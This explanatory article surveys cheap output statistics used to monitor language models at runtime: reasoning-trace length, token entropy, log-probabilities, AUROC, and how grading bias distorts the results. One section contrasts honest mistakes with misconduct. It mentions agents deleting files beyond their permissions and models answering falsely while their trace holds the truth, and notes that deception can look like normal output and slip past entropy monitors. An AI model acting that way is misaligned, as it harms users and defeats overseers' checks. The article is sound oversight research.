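# Cheap surface features of model outputs as runtime risk monitors

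## What counts as a cheap surface feature, and how is a monitor built from one?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and their wrong answers often read as smoothly as their right ones. An operator who wants a warning while the system is running can have a person or a second model check each answer. It is cheaper to use numbers that the system produces anyway, such as the length of the answer, the number of words like "maybe", or how the model spread its probability over the possible next words.

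A *surface feature* is a statistic that a program computes from a model's output text or next-word probabilities, without reading the text for meaning or looking at the model's internal activations. A *monitor* scores outputs while a system runs and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

Researchers disagree about how much such a monitor can do. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, propose the length of a model's written reasoning as a standard baseline for estimating confidence, since it takes no extra work to collect. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that a supervisor who sees only text cannot reliably tell an honest answer from a plausible fabrication.

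### How a model writes, and the numbers that come with it

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them: 131,072 for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, one of the models that Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, tested. At each step the model takes the question and everything written so far and computes a raw score $l_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

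$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_m e^{l_m/T}}$$

The software then draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. A temperature near zero puts almost all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a very high one makes all tokens nearly equally likely.

Reasoning models work through a problem in text, called a *reasoning trace*, before writing the final answer. The essay *what is reasoning* uses GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to show that the same process generates both the trace and the answer. A special marker opens the trace, and a parser routes what follows into a separate stream. Any statistic that can be computed on an answer can therefore be computed on a trace. The simplest is *trace length*, the number of tokens in the trace.

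*Token entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are at step $j$:

$$H_j = -\sum_i p_{i,j} \ln p_{i,j}$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum when every token is equally likely. If a step has only four candidate tokens, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first contributes about 0.03 and each of the others about 0.046, for a total of about 0.17 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If each of the four has probability 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens.

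Entropy describes the whole menu and takes no account of which token the software picked. *Log-probability* is about the pick: it is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it produced. For an answer of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ to a question $q$, the mean log-probability and the perplexity are

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p(t_j \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{-\bar{\ell}}$$

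A four-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.97, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25 has a mean log-probability of −0.55 and a perplexity of 1.74, as if the model had chosen evenly among 1.74 options at each step. The mean divides the summed log-probability by the number of tokens, $n$, because each extra token can only lower the sum, so an undivided log-probability partly measures length.

A related statistic, *self-certainty*, is the divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the answer. Higher values mean the model is more confident. For a vocabulary of size $|V|$, the divergence at one step is $-\ln|V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_i \ln p_{i,j}$. The lopsided four-candidate step scores 2.08, and the even one scores zero.

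Averaging entropy over an answer can hide a brief spike. For example, a sentence may contain near-certain tokens except for one invented date, where the entropy jumps. Moslonka and colleagues start with mean entropy over the answer, then build a second detector that also uses the largest entropy contributions anywhere in the sequence.

Commercial interfaces that provide log-probabilities usually do so only for the top few candidates, so an outsider's entropy sum omits the rest. Moslonka and colleagues found that this omission was small on 180,000 tokens from the Mistral model, where candidates outside the top ten typically held less than one ten-thousandth of the probability. Serving software usually reports log-probabilities as if the temperature $T$ were 1, whatever value the operator used to draw tokens. Lowering the temperature therefore changes which text comes out, but it does not force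 the reported entropy towards zero.

### Signals by the access they need

| What the monitor needs | Typical signals | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| The output text | Length, hedging markers, refusal phrases | Almost none |
| Next-token probabilities | Token entropy, log-probability, perplexity, self-certainty | Almost none, if the interface returns them |
| Several answers to the same question | Agreement between answers, semantic entropy | One more generation per sample |
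| Internal activations | Activation probes | Small, for whoever runs the model |
| A second model | That model's verdict on the text | One more model call |

A *hedging marker* is a word or phrase that expresses doubt, such as "maybe" or "I'm not certain". A *refusal phrase* is one that declines a request, such as "I can't help with that". *Semantic entropy* measures uncertainty over meanings. The operator samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and computes entropy over the groups. The samples "Paris", "It's Paris", "Paris, France" and "Lyon" are four different strings, but they form one group of three and one of one, which gives an entropy of 0.56 nats. An *activation probe* is a small classifier trained on the numbers inside the network, and it is the main alternative to surface features for anyone who can access those numbers.

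Surface features are the signals in the first two rows. Stated confidence also appears in the text, as a percentage or a phrase like "highly likely", but the operator has to change the prompt to ask for it and then interpret the reply. It therefore works best as a comparison.

Token probabilities are a borderline case. Like length, they are a by-product of generation and need no second run, but someone who has only the finished text can't compute them. Mason and Anand exclude interfaces that return log-probabilities from what they call text-only observation. They reason that training can shape wording freely, so a model can learn to sound confident or to hedge on cue, whereas standard training can't easily change the model's entropy without also changing its answers.

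Their impossibility proof rests on cases where a true answer and a fabricated one look identical to the supervisor. Asked what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded, a model may produce the same sentence whether or not Dr Yamamoto exists, and no text statistic can separate two identical sentences. The proof doesn't establish how well text statistics do on average. In their tests, response length alone scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Token entropy, which is computed from the model's token probabilities rather than from the text, scored 0.757. Both features therefore carry some signal, but token entropy carries more.

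### Mistakes and misconduct

A monitor's designer has to distinguish between two kinds of "bad output". One is an honest mistake, such as giving the wrong year for a treaty because the model did not learn the right one in training. The other is unsafe or deceptive conduct, as when a software agent deletes files outside its permissions, or a model gives a false answer although its reasoning trace contains the true one. An answer key is enough to identify a mistake, but identifying misconduct requires a judgement about permission, harm or intent. Even an accurate answer can be misconduct, such as working instructions for a poison.

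Entropy plausibly rises when a model makes a mistake, because a model without the relevant fact may assign similar probabilities to several continuations. The link is loose, since models also produce what Moslonka and colleagues call high-certainty hallucinations, false statements with low entropy. Entropy may have no link to misconduct at all. A model that has learned to carry out a harmful task can give high probability to every token of it, and a successful deception will look like normal output. A feature that detects wrong answers therefore still needs a separate test for detecting misconduct, using examples labelled for that purpose.

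### Building the monitor

Suppose a firm uses a reasoning model to answer tax questions and wants to catch wrong answers before customers see them. The firm picks a feature, such as the length of the reasoning trace, and a direction, such as treating longer traces as riskier. Both choices are guesses until the firm checks them against a sample of past answers that experts have marked right or wrong.

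The next step is to set a threshold. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a developer guide, gives two rules for classification tasks that use log-probabilities. One accepts a label only if the model's probability for it exceeds some level, such as 90%. The other sends the case to a person if the log-probabilities of the top two labels are too close. A gap of 0.1, for example, means that the first choice is only about 1.1 times as likely as the second. A firm can also base the threshold on how many answers its staff can check. If they can check 10%, the firm sets the threshold to flag the riskiest 10%, which is how Mason and Anand compare their monitors.

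When a score crosses the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the system can hold the answer for a human, generate a new one, pass the question to a stronger model or decline to reply. The number of false alarms that is tolerable depends on the response, since an extra model call is much cheaper than a tax adviser's time. Features also become available at different times. Trace length is final only when the trace ends, though a monitor can stop a run that has already passed the limit. Entropy is available after each token.

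A threshold set on one kind of data may not work on another. If the firm sets its threshold on questions about personal tax and then starts taking questions about company tax, the traces may all grow longer, and the old threshold will then flag nearly everything. A difference between the data a monitor was fitted on and the data it is used on is called *distribution shift*.

### Measuring how good it is

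Here are ten invented answers from the tax model, in order of trace length. Four are wrong.

| Tokens | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

With the threshold at 1,000 tokens, the monitor flags the last four answers. These include three of the four wrong answers, so the *true positive rate* is 75%, and one of the six right answers, so the *false positive rate* is 17%. Lowering the threshold to 550 catches every wrong answer but also flags half of the right ones. Raising it to 1,600 flags no right answers but misses half of the wrong ones.

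*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad output scores as riskier than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counted as half. The ten answers make 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The 600-token wrong answer is longer than three of the right ones, the 1,200-token one is longer than five, and the two longest are each longer than all six. The wrong answer is therefore longer in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

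A value below 0.5 means the monitor ranks outputs in the wrong order more often than the right one. Mason and Anand asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers and got values between 0.28 and 0.36, because the models reported the highest confidence on fabrications. Reversing the sign of the score would turn 0.28 into 0.72, but only where confidence is higher on fabrications. Devic and colleagues tested reasoning models on ten datasets and found that higher stated confidence was a useful sign of a correct answer.

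AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Devic and colleagues prefer it for that reason, since a token count has no natural interpretation as a probability. However, AUROC does not determine where to set the threshold. It also does not reflect how common bad outputs are, and when failures are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

*Calibration* is a different property, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Six of the ten tax answers are right, so a program that labeled every answer "60% confident" would have an error of zero, but it would be useless as a monitor, with an AUROC of exactly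 0.5. Devic and colleagues make the same point with a constant 70%.

Trace length, by contrast, ranks answers but doesn't give a probability. The firm can estimate one from its labelled sample, in which five of the six answers under 1,000 tokens were right (83%), compared with one of the four longer answers (25%). Ten answers are far too few for a reliable estimate. Moslonka and colleagues expect their own learned detector to need hundreds to thousands of labelled examples.

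### What commercial interfaces return

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can compute every signal described so far. Most firms rent a model through a provider's API, and the provider decides what data to return. The big providers now give less access to log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a now-archived recipe, showed developers how to get the log-probability of each output token and of up to five alternatives. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can request log-probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept it either. If the same rule applies to that model, customers can't get its token probabilities at any setting.

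Google has moved the same way. J_Kvt reported on its developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities but the newer models did not. J_Kvt was told that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. LossFunctionary got a similar answer about Google's newer Interactions interface in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*. Neither reply mentions Gemini 4. Mason and Anand see an industry trend towards opacity and call the boundary a design choice rather than a technical necessity.

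Raw reasoning traces are mostly unavailable too. OpenAI returns a summary on request but never the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no display setting returns the raw text. On recent Claude models the field is empty by default, and customers who opt in get a summary written by a different model. Google's interface returns only the final output unless the developer turns on thought summaries, according to Google's Japanese-language guide, *Gemini が考えています*. In the company's Agent Studio tool, however, users can inspect the full thinking process, according to Google's *Thinking*.

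These limits apply to customers, but providers can still run richer monitors of their own, as OpenAI does when it checks GPT-6 Astra for misalignment. A customer who counts "maybe" in a summary is measuring the summariser's wording, which may have dropped or added doubt. Length is a more reliable feature, because customers can measure it even when nobody outside the company can read the trace. Anthropic's billed output total includes all thinking tokens, hidden or not, and OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response. Customers need to keep the effort setting fixed for these counts to stay comparable.

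## Are longer answers more likely to be wrong?

In most tests, a language model's wrong answers are longer on average than its right ones. The strength of this link varies widely, as do the explanations for it. Devic and colleagues attribute it to reasoning training, the extra training that teaches a model to write long traces before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured AUROCs for length from 0.521, barely better than guessing, to 0.965, and found strong links on mathematics with or without reasoning training.

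### Trace length against stated confidence

The obvious alternative to trace length that also takes little compute is to ask the model how sure it is. Devic and colleagues compared the two methods on four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, all derived from the open-weight Qwen2.5 family. The ten datasets include medical exams, school science, trivia and guessing a person's income from census details. Each model answered 1,000 questions per dataset, under three prompts that asked for confidence as a phrase, as a number from 0 to 100, or alongside five candidate answers.

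Averaged over the datasets and prompts, the AUROCs for the 32B models were:

| Model | Stated confidence | Trace length | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| iw-SFT | 0.725 | 0.732 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.723 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.685 | 0.601 | 0.684 |

For the four reasoning models, trace length comes within 0.03 of stated confidence and beats it twice. Devic and colleagues also combined the two scores by rescaling each to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then adding them, with shorter traces counting as more confident. At the 32B size, the sum was the best of the three scores in 110 of the 120 combinations of reasoning model, dataset and prompt. This method needs no labelled answers, but it does need a batch of outputs to calculate the mean and standard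 deviation, so a live monitor would have to use past traffic.

Adding the length and stated-confidence scores works because they carry partly different information. Among answers with the same stated confidence, the longer ones were still more often wrong. Stated confidence is also coarse: when asked for a number, Skywork-OR1 gave only multiples of five, with 85 and 95 especially common. Many answers therefore tie, and length can separate them.

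Length also predicts errors when the prompt doesn't ask for confidence. For OpenThinker2, its average AUROC was 0.735 with a prompt that requested only the answer and 0.738 with the numeric confidence prompt.

The claim about training is based on the last row of the table. In the ordinary chat model, length was a weak signal, and adding it to stated confidence brought no improvement.

### Why would wrong answers run long?

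Harder questions take more steps and are easier to get wrong, so length could just reflect difficulty. Devic and colleagues checked this by running OpenThinker2 on 10,000 problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset with difficulty levels based on repeated ratings by the model GPT-4o. Right answers got longer as the level rose, but within each level, length still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings therefore don't fully explain the link between length and errors. This control is coarse, because two problems at the same level can still differ a lot in how hard they are for OpenThinker2.

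Another suspect is the training algorithm. Many developers train reasoning models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to one question, a checker scores them, and each answer gets an *advantage* $A$, which is its score relative to the group's average. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so in an answer of $t$ tokens, each token gets a push of roughly

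$$\frac{A}{t}$$

When a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.002 if the answer has 500 tokens, but only −0.0002 if it has 5,000. Per token, training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and rewards short right answers more than long ones. Over many rounds, this alone could make wrong answers long, whether or not the model is uncertain.

A variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO drops the division by length. Devic and colleagues trained the same 7B chat model on competition mathematics with each algorithm for about 200 steps. Length's average AUROC on the ten datasets rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so length became a better signal even without the length bias.

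Average lengths can be a misleading measure of the signal, as the trivia results show. After GRPO, wrong answers averaged 2,846 characters and right ones 795. After Dr. GRPO the gap was much smaller, 1,314 against 1,003, yet length was better at separating wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.683 against 0.643 after GRPO. The GRPO medians of 836 and 631 characters indicate that a few very long wrong answers produced most of the gap in averages. Such outliers can greatly raise an average but have little effect on AUROC.

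This experiment shows that GRPO's length bias is not a necessary cause, but the improvement it explains is about 0.03 AUROC on a small model. The bias is harder to rule out for the stronger 32B models. They were all trained, directly or through a predecessor, on traces written by DeepSeek-R1, and may have inherited its patterns. Skywork-OR1's developers removed the length division from their training, but they started from R1-Distill, and Devic and colleagues acknowledge that the length gap could date from that earlier stage.

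Devic and colleagues favour an explanation based on *forking tokens*, which a model tends to pick at moments of high entropy, when the text could easily have continued differently. To find them, they estimated the entropy at each step from the 30 most likely candidates, averaged it for each token the model wrote, and kept the 50 tokens with the highest averages in each dataset. They excluded tokens that appeared in fewer than 20 responses, which would mostly have been answers to particular questions. "Maybe", "perhaps" and "wait" are on Skywork-OR1's list, but so are "another", "also" and "how".

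The proposed mechanism is that a model without a settled answer passes through more forks, and each fork adds more text. Across the ten datasets, the median rank correlation between the number of forking tokens in a trace and its length was well above 0.8 for the two reasoning models tested. For OpenThinker2, the forking-token count had an average AUROC of 0.738, about the same as the 0.728 for length in that experiment. Adding the two scores gave 0.739, so they seem to carry nearly the same information.

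That leaves open whether forking tokens explain the length of a trace or length explains the number of forking tokens. A trace that is twice as long will contain more of almost every common word, including forking tokens. Althoubi found that a count of hedging words, many of which are also forking tokens, lost its signal on one mathematics test after removing the part predicted by length. Forking tokens describe well what fills the long traces, but the present evidence that they explain why those traces end in errors is weaker.

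### Open-ended mathematics and multiple choice

Althoubi's study isolates the effect of reasoning more cleanly because Qwen3, a newer family than Qwen2.5, can answer with its reasoning mode on or off using the same weights (the numbers set by training). Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, along with two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 chat models, and counted each Qwen3 mode as a separate model, for eight in total. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, giving 74,944 samples. The problems came from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AMC and AIME contain open-ended mathematics problems from competitions. GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice, with four options on graduate-level science in the first and ten options across many subjects in the second.

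Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on the mathematics and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice. An automatic exact-match check graded the answers, so a grader's bias against long text can't explain these scores.

Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be a stronger signal in the reasoning models. On MATH-500 it was not:

| Model on MATH-500 | Reasoning | Length AUROC |
|---|---|---|
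| Gemma-3-27B | No | 0.929 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | Yes | 0.897 |
| Gemma-3-12B | No | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 0.865 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | Yes | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.838 |

The average score is 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. The Gemma-3 results matter most because, according to Althoubi, those models had no reasoning training, whereas Qwen3 has had it even when reasoning is switched off. Switching reasoning on raised the score in both Qwen3 pairs, by 0.030 and 0.011, but these differences are small compared with the gap between mathematics and multiple choice.

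Althoubi attributes the conflict between the two studies to answer format. Eight of Devic and colleagues' ten datasets are multiple choice, and none is open-ended mathematics. Harder problems in open-ended mathematics need longer derivations, so length increases with difficulty over a wide range. On a knowledge question, a model may have little to work through whether or not it knows the answer. Length is therefore informative on mathematics even without reasoning training, but that training could be what makes it informative on knowledge questions.

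Multiple choice has another handicap, which is luck. A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question will still be right a quarter of the time, and nothing in its output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi works out how much this costs. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is $a = K + (1-K)c$, which gives

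$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{highest possible AUROC} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

The first term covers right answers that the model reached without guessing, which an ideal signal would always rank as safer than wrong ones. The second covers lucky guesses, which no signal can distinguish from wrong answers better than chance. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond right, counting only responses that named one of the options. Under this assumption about guessing, it got 18.1% right without guessing, and 53% of its right answers were luck. Even an ideal signal would then score only 0.735.

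Luck can't explain all of the gap. Qwen3-8B with reasoning answered 83.3% of the ten-option MMLU-Pro questions correctly, which puts the ceiling on its length score at 0.989. No model's length score exceeded 0.798 on either multiple-choice test.

Answer format also only loosely explains the results of Devic and colleagues. Their two free-response datasets are both trivia-style. Length scored between 0.723 and 0.851 on TriviaQA for the 32B reasoning models, but never passed 0.745 on NonambigQA. On MMLU, which is multiple choice, it reached 0.829. Multiple-choice traces can also be long. Qwen3-8B with reasoning averaged 9,458 tokens on the multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond, compared with 5,251 on the open-ended MATH-500. All of Althoubi's open-ended problems are mathematics, so the study can't fully separate the effect of answer format from that of subject. The usefulness of length probably depends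 on whether harder problems make the model write more, and open-ended mathematics is the clearest case where they do.

### Hard questions or bad attempts?

Length may have a high AUROC because hard questions produce both long answers and many errors, or because wrong attempts at a given question run longer than right ones.

In an invented example, a model answers an easy question ten times, using 400 tokens each time, and is right nine times. It answers a hard question ten times, using 2,000 tokens each time, and is right three times. Across all 20 attempts, length predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.81. Within either question, length can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because all ten attempts are equally long. An operator could therefore use length to decide which questions to send to an expert, but not to pick the best of several attempts at the same question.

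Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, compared the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same problem. They had two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 attempt 150 mathematics problems ten times each, and dropped the problems on which all ten attempts were right or all were wrong. For each remaining problem, they compared the average length of the right and wrong attempts. The wrong ones were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5B model and 5,910 for the 7B model.

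Difficulty can't explain this gap, since the comparison is between answers to the same question, which is a stronger control than the difficulty levels in DeepMath. Because of the filtering, the comparison covers only problems that a model sometimes gets right. The figures are also averages, which a few runaway attempts can raise, as they did after GRPO. Yi and colleagues reproduce one such attempt, in which the 1.5B model, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, ends up repeating "Wait" among sentence fragments.

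Part of the link between length and error comes from attempts that reach the token limit before giving an answer, since these are as long as the system allows and are graded as wrong. In Althoubi's data, Qwen3-8B with reasoning hit the limit of 32,768 tokens on 9.2% of its attempts at AIME. It got 27.8% of all attempts wrong, and more than a quarter of those had no answer the grader could extract. An operator can catch unfinished attempts without a length threshold by checking whether the run finished.

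Unfinished runs don't fully explain the link between length and error. Gemma-3-27B had a length score of 0.929 on MATH-500 even though it hit the limit on fewer than one in a thousand attempts.

### Does length cause the errors?

If long reasoning itself caused errors, cutting it short would reduce them, so length could be used to prevent errors as well as to warn of them. The comparisons so far can't establish that long reasoning causes errors, because they only cover the lengths that models happen to produce.

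In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the reasoning trace directly. They asked Google's Gemma 4 model 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, and recorded its answers with an empty trace. They then asked again, but filled the trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) before the same answer. At each length, they checked that this answer was still the model's most likely continuation.

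A length monitor would assign a much higher risk score to the answer "white" after 20,000 tokens of counting than to the same answer with no counting, although both are equally correct. Length can therefore rise without any rise in error, so it is an indirect sign that works only as long as something else, such as difficulty or a failed approach, makes the traces long.

The experiment doesn't show that long reasoning is harmless. Counting has no steps that could go wrong, and the questions were easy. Braun and colleagues also held the answers fixed to see which uncertainty scores respond to padding. In a real derivation, each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which pushing a model to reason past its natural stopping point lowered its accuracy.

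Evidence on whether shortening answers makes them more accurate is mixed. Yi and colleagues trained models to write less by rewarding right answers and penalising each attempt for its distance from the length of the shortest right one. On mathematics, two versions of their 1.5B model wrote 77.6% and 79.2% fewer tokens than the original, and accuracy rose by 2.5% and 3.2%. On HumanEval, a programming test, one of these versions wrote 1,551 tokens instead of 5,123, and accuracy fell from 72% to 62.8%. Evidently, much of the original length was unnecessary for the mathematics, but some of it helped with the code. Training also changes more than length, so neither result isolates the effect of length.

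Whether length causes errors matters less for detecting them than for preventing them, because length can be a useful warning sign even if it isn't a cause. But this makes it a less reliable sign, because anything that lengthens a trace for another reason, such as a prompt that asks for thorough checking, will also raise the risk score.

### Where length fails

Answer length did not predict errors on one set of very hard questions. In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two benchmarks. On Omni-MATH, a set of mathematics problems where both models got about 70% right, accuracy fell as reasoning traces grew, by 6.2% per extra 1,000 words for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many expert fields and where both got about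 9% right, accuracy stayed low and showed no pattern with length. The researchers conclude that length predicts correctness only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, which a model can often do but hasn't mastered.

Devic and colleagues found a similar pattern. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the 32B reasoning models got 39% to 46% right, and length scored only 0.554 to 0.638. Across their ten datasets, length tended to score higher where a model was more accurate, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74 for the three reasoning models they plotted. Stated confidence also scored lower on hard datasets, so switching to it would not solve the problem.

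However, low accuracy alone doesn't make length uninformative. Qwen3-8B with reasoning off got 19% of its AIME attempts right, and length still scored at least 0.757 there, as it did in all of Althoubi's mathematics tests. An open-ended format isn't enough to make length informative either, since Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A plausible reason for the difference is that AIME contains a single kind of problem, so a long attempt usually means a hard one. In an exam that covers dozens of fields, length also reflects how much writing each field requires.

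Length is also a weak predictor of errors when the uncertainty comes from missing information, which more reasoning can't supply. In the census task, two people with the same age, schooling and job may have incomes on opposite sides of the threshold. The 32B reasoning models got more than 70% of these questions right, yet length scored only 0.564 to 0.722.

This relationship can reverse. For the 7B chat model that Devic and colleagues started from in their GRPO experiment, length scored 0.434 on NonambigQA, so longer answers there were slightly more likely to be right.

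Even where length works well, it misses wrong answers that are short. Braun and colleagues pooled outputs from three recent reasoning models on four benchmarks. The median wrong output was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the two distributions overlapped heavily, and length's average AUROC was 0.686. These figures exclude unfinished outputs, which would have been easy to detect.

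Typical lengths also vary widely between models and tasks. On MATH-500, Gemma-3-27B averaged 771 tokens and Olmo-3-Think-7B averaged 6,105, although length ranked both models' answers well. Qwen3-8B with reasoning averaged 5,251 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,058 on AIME. An alarm set at 10,000 tokens, nearly double Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 average, would go off for an AIME attempt of average length, even though the model gets 72% of AIME problems right.

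## How much of the apparent signal comes from the way answers are graded?

To compute an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Althoubi used exact match, which suits a number or an option letter. Sentences are harder to grade because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are both right but share only one word. Many researchers use approximate graders, and several popular ones mark long answers down. Length can then look like a sign of error partly because the grader marks long correct answers wrong.

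*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used automatic graders, and only 14 of those 61 checked the grader against human judgements. Nineteen papers graded answers by their word overlap with a reference answer.

### How a shared bias distorts AUROC

ROUGE-L, a widely used overlap score, finds the longest run of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that run divided by the length of the answer, and recall is the same run divided by the length of the reference. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Paris" and a right answer of $n$ words contains it once, precision is $1/n$ and recall is 1, so

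$$F_1 = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

When answers are graded by word overlap with the reference answer "Paris", "Paris" scores 1 and "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29. Researchers often set the pass mark at 0.3, so the full sentence fails, as does every other correct answer of six words or more.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved what grading errors do to AUROC. The measured AUROC compares answers that the grader marked right with answers that it marked wrong. Let $p$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $q$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. The pairs then fall into three groups:

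- In a share $pq$ of pairs, both marks are correct, and the risk score ranks the pair properly with probability $A$, its true AUROC.
- In a share $(1-p)(1-q)$, both marks are wrong, so the score appears to succeed with probability $1-A$.
- In the rest, both answers are really right or both are really wrong, and the score can do no better than a coin toss.

These probabilities hold if the grader's errors have nothing to do with the risk score. Adding up the groups and simplifying gives

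$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (p+q-1)\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $p = q = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.8 falls to 0.74 and one of 0.7 falls to 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but the better score still has the higher AUROC as long as $p+q$ exceeds 1.

The formula fails when the grading errors are related to the risk score. The measured AUROC is too high if the grader tends to wrongly fail answers that the score rates as risky, and too low if it tends to wrongly pass them. The size of the distortion differs between scores, so a worse score can have a higher measured AUROC than a better one.

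For example, suppose a model gives one right and one wrong answer at each of four lengths, and the grader fails everything longer than five words:

| Words in the answer | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's mark for the right answer | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Grader's mark for the wrong answer | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Length doesn't predict correctness here, so its true AUROC is 0.5. But the grader passes only the two shortest right answers and fails the other six answers. Of the 12 pairs of a passed and a failed answer, length ranks nine correctly, ties on two and gets one wrong, for a measured AUROC of 0.83. A perfect detector whose scores are unrelated to length would also measure 0.83 on average, down from 1, so AUROC under this grader can't separate a perfect detector from a useless one.

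### Changing only the grader

Santilli and colleagues tested seven graders on four question-answering datasets, with four models of about 7 billion parameters and eight uncertainty scores. Some graders measured word overlap, some measured similarity between numerical representations of meaning, and some were judge models, which assess whether an answer matches the reference. Changing the grader changed how the uncertainty scores ranked. Answer length, included as a baseline, was competitive under the overlap and similarity graders but came last under the judge models.

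To find out which graders to trust, Santilli and colleagues collected four human verdicts on each of 450 answers. Judge models agreed with people best, followed by ROUGE-L recall. ROUGE-L recall does not depend on the answer's length, but a model can exploit it by listing several guesses alongside the right one.

Poor grading lowers the measured performance of the best detectors most. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven uncertainty scores using human labels, then again with automatic graders of varying quality. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the score that ranked first under human labels had an average rank of 6.3 out of 7 under the worst graders. Random errors explain part of the loss, because the factor $p+q-1$ lowers results far above 0.5 by more points than results near it. But random errors alone would leave the order unchanged, so the change in ranking must come from errors that affect some scores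 more than others.

Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing which grader to use. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared 14 methods in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. Answer length ranked in the top three in 31% of cases when the reference was an average over several judge models, and in 56% when they picked the most favourable grader each time. Even the lower figure suggests that length has some real signal.

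### What remains under a better grader

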